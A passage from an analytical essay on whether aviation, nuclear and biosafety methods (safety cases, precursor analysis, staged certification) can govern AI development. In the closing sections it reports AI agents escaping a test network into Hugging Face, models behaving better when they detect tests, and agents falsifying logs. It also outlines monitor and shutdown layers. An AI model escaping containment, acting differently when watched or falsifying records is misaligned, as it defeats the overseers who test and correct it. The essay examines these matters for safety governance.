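| Safety case before frontier training | Unsettled | Unsettled | OpenAI proposed it in September |

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that a developer's own test can stop the release of a product the developer wanted to sell. It doesn't show what result the model needed to pass, or whether a slightly better model would have gone on sale. A decision about public release also comes too late to prevent harm during internal testing. OpenAI was testing the agents internally when they broke into Hugging Face, so refusing to release them to the public would not have prevented the intrusion.

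The NRC avoids this problem at reactors by requiring most of the evidence before anyone loads fuel. OpenAI's September proposal would similarly have safety cases come before further frontier training. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

A developer might claim in a safety case for a training run that no agent in the run will act on a system outside the test network. The developer would divide this into smaller claims, for example that the network has no route out, that a monitor would catch an agent that found one, and that staff could shut the agent down before it did harm. Each needs its own evidence. Some of that evidence could come from following the federal agencies' advice on restarting after an incident, which includes testing the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanism, then replaying the original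 incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it.

In a safety case, unlike a list of tests, a reader can see which evidence each claim depends on and object to gaps. For instance, if the monitor and the network limits rely on the same software, one fault could defeat both. A safety case still fails if people write it to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the fleet had flown successfully for 30 years.

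A safety case can also become outdated, as Boeing's hazard assessment did when engineers made MCAS more powerful. Models change throughout training, so a safety case for a training run would have to cover the abilities the model might gain before the run ends, or require the developer to stop and revise the case when new abilities appear.

Competition is the main practical objection to stopping. A company that pauses alone gives its rivals time to catch up. Anthropic's safety policy used to include a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped this promise and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors. The FAA's limits on diversion time don't put an airline at this disadvantage, because they apply to its competitors too. OpenAI called for mandatory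 national regulation in September, which would address the objection if the rules covered every developer.

The other objection is that developers are judging their own work. They know their models best and can test them long before an outsider could, but they also have a financial interest in the results when a model is waiting for release. Boeing was in the same position with the 737 MAX, which its own engineers knew best. The federal practices recommend starting or resuming a run only when the company's leadership is satisfied with the risk, which leaves the decision with the people who have most to gain from going ahead.

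Developers have offered to give outsiders more access. Anthropic committed in September to embedding independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. At the end of the month six technology companies signed a White House accord that includes outside auditors, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The METR investigation suggests that evaluators would need to choose their own questions, see records from before the company noticed a problem, and publish their findings even when unfavourable.

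## What the methods need, and which technologies can supply it

The aviation and nuclear cases suggest that near-miss reporting, precursor analysis and staged certification depend on six conditions:

1. Somebody knows the path to the accident.
2. Precursors are frequent enough to count.
3. The design stays stable while evidence builds up.
4. Someone can see the event and report it.
5. Someone with authority acts on the report.
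6. An early failure is survivable.

The three methods don't all need the same conditions. An airport can repaint a confusing sign without knowing exactly how it might cause a crash, but an analyst cannot score a reactor event without tracing a path from it to core damage. Staged certification relies heavily on the third condition, because a test of one design is poor evidence about a different one.

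| Case | 1. Path known | 2. Precursors frequent | 3. Design stable | 4. Seen and reported | 5. Acted on | 6. Early failure survivable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's reporting system | Often | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Washington collision | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reactor precursor programme | If modelled | Barely | Partly | Yes | Usually | Usually |
| Davis-Besse, 1977 | Yes | Barely | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
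| Davis-Besse, 2002 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Late | Yes |
| Twin-engine flights | Not for shared causes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Licensing of Vogtle 3 | Mostly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, at low power |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Misjudged | No | No | Partly | Late | By luck |

The most common failure was a failure to act. The FAA left the helicopter route at Washington where it was, and nobody warned other crews after the valve stuck open at Davis-Besse in 1977. NASA's reporting system has this weakness by design, because it leaves corrective action to others. Connell explains in *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* that the system does not monitor or demand such action, because even a subtle appearance of bias could make people less willing to report.

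At Davis-Besse in 2002, the fourth condition failed because nobody could see the metal under the acid. The precursor programme and the rules for twin-engine flights are weakest on the first condition, since their calculations may omit a flood or a shared fuel problem. Vogtle 3 had no operating record, and the reviews and tests did not catch a fault in its turbine logic.

On the 737 MAX, the third condition failed before the others and caused the first to fail too, because Boeing's hazard assessment no longer described the aircraft. The crew on the flight before the first crash survived because a third pilot happened to be in the cockpit. Of the three methods, only staged certification can deliberately make early failures survivable, for example by starting a reactor at low power.

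### Why testing cannot replace a service record

Two papers published in 1993 argued that no practical amount of testing could show software to be as reliable as an airliner's critical systems must be. If they are right, a manufacturer cannot make up for the lack of a service record by testing its software.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight computer that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. A computer that just met this limit would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. A tester running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

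They then examined two shortcuts. The first is to repair each bug as it appears, plot the falling failure rate, and extend the trend. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on fewer than one in 1,000 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 repairs. But each remaining bug causes failures less often than the one before, so finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. The forecast also assumes that a trend fitted to six points continues while the failure rate falls by another 11 orders of magnitude.

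The second shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions outvote any that fails. As with two engines, the calculation assumes that failures are independent. Butler and Finelli pointed out that no feasible experiment could confirm this at such low failure rates. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had tested 27 versions of one program. They found that the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict, because a case that confuses one programmer often confuses others.

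Software that seldom has to act is an exception. If a system received one input a month and a tester could run each input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. Flight controls process at least ten inputs a second, so the exception does not apply to them.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion from a different starting point. They asked what somebody with no other knowledge of a program should expect after it has run for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another t hours is roughly

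t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After a year without failures, the chance of a second such year is only about one half, and the chance of ten more is one in 11. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest." According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the main international standard for safety-related electronics recommends statistical testing but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

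Later work shows how much other evidence can add. In 2013 Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo started from the probability that a program has no dangerous faults at all, which engineers might base on mathematical proofs and careful reviews. Suppose they put it at 90%, and the program then runs for a year without failing. Let x be the probability that a faulty version would have survived that year. The chance of a failure in the second year is

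0.1(x − x²) / (0.9 + 0.1x).

This chance is never more than 2.6%, whatever the value of x, because a very faulty program would probably have failed already and a slightly faulty one will probably last another year. Over any longer period the chance stays below 10%.

This is a large improvement on one half, but most of the improvement comes from the 90%, which the year of running barely tests. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that anyone who believes in a one-in-a-billion failure rate after a feasible test must have nearly believed it before the test. The prior evidence therefore has to be good, and the best kind is probably a long record from very similar machines.

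### Downer's argument about airliners and reactors

John Downer, who studies technology and risk at the University of Bristol, believes that airliners owe their reliability to such a record. Downer (2024), in *Rational Accidents*, develops the argument at book length. Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, gives a shorter version, which has these steps:

1. A regulator must judge a new airliner before it carries passengers. No test is long enough, so engineers test the parts and combine the results, assuming that backup parts fail independently.
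2. The answer is right only if the tests resemble real use in every way that matters, and nobody can list all those ways. To test engines, technicians fire freshly killed birds into them, because thawed ones have lost moisture. Experts still disagree about the type, number and speed of the birds. Such doubts hardly matter for a failure rate of one in 1,000, but they do for one in a billion.
3. The predictions should therefore be unreliable. Yet airliners have flown enough hours to check them, and they have mostly been right.
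4. The explanation is that a new airliner is never very new. Manufacturers waited until military aircraft had used electronic flight controls and composite materials for decades before adopting them. Regulators can then assume that a new model will be about as reliable as the last one.
5. Crashes and near misses corrected what the tests had missed. After two Comet airliners broke up in the 1950s, engineers learned that stress at the corners of the windows had cracked the cabin.
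6. Reactors are few, and their designs vary widely. Even two of the same type differ because builders adapt them to the site. Nuclear regulators therefore really do depend on tests and models, and should not claim the confidence that aviation has earned.

*Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) discusses the 1988 Aloha Airlines flight on which part of the roof tore off an old Boeing 737 after small fatigue cracks had joined up. Downer's term "rational accident" means a failure caused by a belief that was reasonable but wrong.

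Concorde is Downer's test case, because its designers broke with almost everything that earlier airliners had proved. It crashed once in about 50,000 flights, a rate he considers at least ten times worse than a conventional airliner's. If its true rate had been one crash per million flights, it would still have had about a 5% chance of crashing at least once in that many flights. The evidence therefore favours him, but it rests on a single accident. That accident was also less surprising than his theory suggests. A burst tyre led to a ruptured fuel tank, and burst tyres had punctured Concorde's tanks before.

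Downer answers some of his critics. Walter Vincenti and Edward Constant argued that engineers need things that work more than they need certainty, and that most things do work. Downer agrees, except where people demand almost no failures. Rebecca Slayton and Graham Spinardi found that many engineers regarded Boeing's move to composites as a radical innovation. Downer replies that this only shows how conservative the engineers are. His reply is weak, because if he can call any successful change small, no airliner could count against his theory.

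Reactor statistics are also more informative than he allows. He writes that 400 reactors running since the start of the nuclear age without one accident would still provide only a tenth of the necessary evidence. Over sixty years, they would accumulate 24,000 reactor-years, enough to rule out accident rates above one in 8,000 reactor-years. That is close to the NRC's usual benchmark for core damage, one in 10,000. He is right that such a record could not confirm the much lower rates that companies claim for new designs. But the estimates he cites for actual meltdowns, between one in 1,300 and one in 3,600 reactor-years, are good evidence that the world's reactors as a group have not met even the NRC's benchmark.

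The best reply to Downer is that reactors have precursors as well as accidents. Operators have started emergency generators many thousands of times, so analysts know fairly well how often the generators fail. The fall in significant precursors since the 1970s is also informative. However, precursor scores come from the same models that Downer distrusts, so they cannot reveal an accident path that all of those models omit.

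*Your Book Review*, an essay on Thomas Wellock's history of nuclear risk assessment, defends the method by saying that Toledo "is protected by a methodology." Davis-Besse, the plant near Toledo, is a poor example because workers found the hole during a repair, three years before analysts scored it.

Some of Downer's advice would make sense even if he were wrong about reactors. He wants governments to study the consequences of a meltdown as well as its probability, plan evacuations for large releases, and reconsider putting several reactors on one site. A containment building that works, as the one at Three Mile Island largely did, makes it less important to know exactly how often cores will melt.

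The 737 MAX shows the limits of relying on a familiar design, since the part that failed was new. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer attributes the two crashes to avoidable shortcomings. He adds that no rule can perfectly define a "light modification," so safety depends partly on whether managers will turn down a profitable change.

### Are accidents inevitable?

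The sociologist Charles Perrow argued more broadly in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will sooner or later have serious accidents, however well people run them. These technologies are complex, meaning that their parts interact in ways operators can neither foresee nor quickly understand. They are also tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. A nuclear reactor has both properties. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a cancelled lecture does not stop the library from operating. In his view, extra safety devices could make matters worse by adding complexity.

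Three Mile Island was Perrow's main example, and the operators there did not understand what was happening. But several engineers elsewhere already understood the danger, and a warning to the plants would probably have prevented the accident. Fukushima fits his argument better, because one wave disabled many safety systems within minutes.

Researchers at Berkeley took the opposite view after studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant to learn how some organisations do dangerous work for years with very few accidents. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists practices that this school recommends, including backup channels for communication and decisions, constant training, learning from near misses, and giving authority to the people closest to a problem. The tower controllers at Washington, who were closest to the problem, proposed a solution but had no authority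 to move the route.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) using the American nuclear arsenal. No weapon had ever gone off by accident, which seemed to favour the Berkeley group, so Sagan looked at near misses. One night during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove towards them, flashing his headlights, and stopped them before they took off.

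Sagan also found that backups could create new dangers. In the 1960s, bombers carrying nuclear weapons flew near the early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, so that someone would notice if the Soviets destroyed it. In 1968 one of these bombers crashed a few miles from the base. If one of its bombs had exploded, commanders could have mistaken the explosion for the Soviet attack that the bomber was there to detect.

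Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better. His evidence shows that the arsenal was more dangerous than its accident count suggested, and that officials often learned little from their close calls. It does not show that an accidental explosion was inevitable. A supporter of the Berkeley school could count it as a success that somebody stopped the fighters.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2015), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that the whole debate confuses reliability with safety. The MCAS software, for example, worked as Boeing had designed it, and it crashed two aircraft. An organisation can likewise follow its procedures perfectly and still have an accident if the procedures are wrong, as the operators' training was at Three Mile Island.

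### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how people come to accept a danger without noticing. Her case was the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts aboard. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and on earlier flights hot gas had burned into some of the rings. The design did not allow for any burning. But the shuttles came back safely, so engineers and managers began to treat some burning as normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, objected to officials describing a ring burned a third of the way through as having a "safety factor of three."

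According to Vaughan, the people involved thought the launch was safe and were not weighing lives against the schedule. Her theory also fits the helicopter route at Washington, where each harmless pass made the next seem more ordinary.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are drifting in the same way. They look for four mechanisms:

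- Production pressure shifts the burden of proof to those who want to wait.
- Past success gives false assurance.
- The division of labour keeps warnings from the people who could act on them.
- Outside oversight loses its independence.

They support this with the race between developers, the departures of safety researchers, and safety policies that the companies write and enforce themselves.

Their evidence that the pressures exist is convincing, but their evidence of drift is much weaker. They chose three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that these cases cannot show how often the same pressures end in failure. Three Mile Island also fits poorly, because the operators' central mistake was following their training. The 737 MAX had hardly any record of success that could have made people complacent. Deviance also requires an existing standard,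 which NASA had for its O-rings but AI developers are still writing.

Barkett and colleagues concede that the same facts would fit companies that are learning under difficult conditions. To tell the difference, they suggest looking at what prompts a company to change its safety policy. Changes that follow discoveries about safety would suggest learning, while loosening the policy when competitors get ahead would suggest that deviance is becoming normal. There are examples of both so far. Anthropic decided not to pause unless it has a significant lead over competitors, while OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of a test result. Researchers would need many more decisions, coded by people who do not know which answer the theory predicts.

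Their advice on staged release does not depend on proving drift. They want each step to require evidence of safety, and they want people who are not responsible for shipping a release to have the power to stop it. The NRC already works this way before a new reactor loads fuel.

### Recombinant DNA: rules before any known harm

By the early 1970s biologists could cut DNA from one organism and splice it into another. Some feared that a common gut bacterium, *Escherichia coli*, might pick up a gene that made it dangerous and then spread from the laboratory. Nobody had seen this happen or knew whether it could.

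In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments, such as putting DNA from tumour viruses into bacteria. The following February about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could go ahead if the precautions matched the suspected danger. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biology, turned this agreement into detailed rules in June 1976.

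The rules combined two kinds of containment. Physical containment had four levels, from an ordinary laboratory to a sealed one with airlocks. Biological containment meant using bacteria that could hardly live outside the laboratory. At the second of its three levels, no more than about one cell in 100 million was supposed to survive there. The rules also banned some experiments and generally limited cultures to 10 litres. A dense culture of that size holds roughly 10¹³ bacteria, so about 100,000 might survive if somebody poured it all down the drain. Weakened bacteria therefore had to be combined with the volume limit and physical barriers.

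NIH researchers then tested the danger in a high-security laboratory by putting the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli* and giving the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. Other specialists reviewed the evidence on the standard laboratory strain and concluded that it was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. The NIH began to relax the rules in 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments with that strain needed only ordinary precautions.

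The first two conditions were missing, since researchers knew of no path to an accident and had no precursors to count. The approach worked anyway because they could make early failures survivable and kept using the same strain, so each result applied to the next experiment. The fifth condition held where the NIH paid for the work, because a university that broke the rules could lose its grants. Private companies followed the rules voluntarily.

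The rules may have been relaxed as much because of expert judgement as because of experience. A few years without a known illness could not rule out a rare disaster, and the experts who judged the danger belonged to a profession that wanted to continue its work. Their judgement was probably right, though. Perrow's book counted recombinant DNA among the technologies in which grave accidents are "normal," but nobody has traced an epidemic to the experiments that these rules covered.

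### Artificial intelligence and the six conditions

The second condition is the easiest for AI to meet. A fleet of airliners takes months to build up enough engine-hours for an assessment, but a developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Some precursors are also common, such as GPT-6 Astra's unrequested attacks in the British tests.

The ways AI could cause an accident are only partly known. Analysts could draw an event tree for an agent that breaks out of a test network, much like the one for a reactor that loses outside power. In this tree, the agent finds a route out, the monitor misses it, and the staff fail to stop it in time. Analysts could measure the probability of each step in trials. But there is no agreed list of the other ways AI could cause a catastrophe, so a low probability for this sequence would not show that the total risk is low. A reactor risk estimate that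 left out floods would have the same gap.

The third condition is less well met. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra only a month after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, and a year of evidence about one model may be of little use in judging its successor. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes how even a single model can gain abilities after training, when it gets more computing time for each answer or when somebody connects it to tools and a lasting memory. Safety tests done before such a change apply to a weaker system than the one in use, as Boeing's hazard assessment did.

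A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected a laboratory emissions test and cut pollution during the test. A language model can change its behaviour in this way without being programmed to. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported in 2025 that models sometimes detected that they were being tested and misbehaved less when they did.

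If a model misbehaves on one real task in 100 but recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those, testers will see misbehaviour in about one run in 1,000, a tenth of the true rate. More tests of the same kind will make them more confident in that wrong figure. An engine cannot recognise a test, which is one reason regulators can trust its shutdown rate.

Developers' logs should help with the fourth condition, but agents have falsified some logs, and one company took 72 days to notice a false tip to the police. The fifth condition depends mostly on the developers.

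The sixth has held in the incidents of 2026 so far, but relying on that would be a mistake. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, much as the FAA can ground a fleet, but it cannot recall one whose weights it has published. AI also has no close equivalent to biological containment. The weakened bacteria had built-in limits and did not look for gaps in the laboratory's defences, whereas OpenAI's agents found a way out of their test network.

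A developer could improve some of these conditions by keeping one version in use for longer, repeating tests whenever the model gets new tools, and comparing the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use. Keeping a version for longer would hurt the developer most, because a rival might release a better model in the meantime.

### For and against the analogies

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Most concern weapons, treaties and competition between states, which have little to do with precursors or licensing. A smaller, newer group covers reactor safety, often alongside aviation, medicines or finance, and Hatz finds these works fairly optimistic. Their proposals include an outside regulator with deep technical knowledge, limits on risk that developers must show they have met, and a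 list of reportable incidents that developers draw up in advance.

Supporters can point out that these methods have already moved between very different fields. Connell reports that the nuclear industry adopted a version of NASA's confidential reporting, and that NASA signed an agreement in 2000 to build one for Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. Nurses and pilots have similar reasons to keep quiet about a mistake, even though surgery is not much like flying. A federal law kept the hospital reports out of court, but the proposed exchange for AI incidents has no such protection. Connell was a NASA official describing her own agency's system, so she had reason to be enthusiastic, and she gives no figures for harm prevented in hospitals.

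The case against applying these methods to AI begins with the differences Hatz lists between AI and nuclear technology. AI is software, which is hard to track, and it has uses throughout the economy. Private companies lead its development, and it changes faster than institutions can respond. There is also no agreement about its risks like the one that followed Hiroshima. Downer adds a more basic objection. If aviation's methods cannot give us the same confidence in reactors as in aircraft, they should give us even less in a technology with no settled design.

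Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when it fails, because learning why a nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself a lesson. That is true, but if good and bad fits both count in the analogy's favour, it is almost impossible to fault. Asking what each borrowed practice depends on is more useful. Confidential reporting needs people who see problems and trust whoever receives their reports, and AI companies could arrange that now. A limit like the one on engine shutdowns needs a stable design and an honest count, and no developer can yet offer both.
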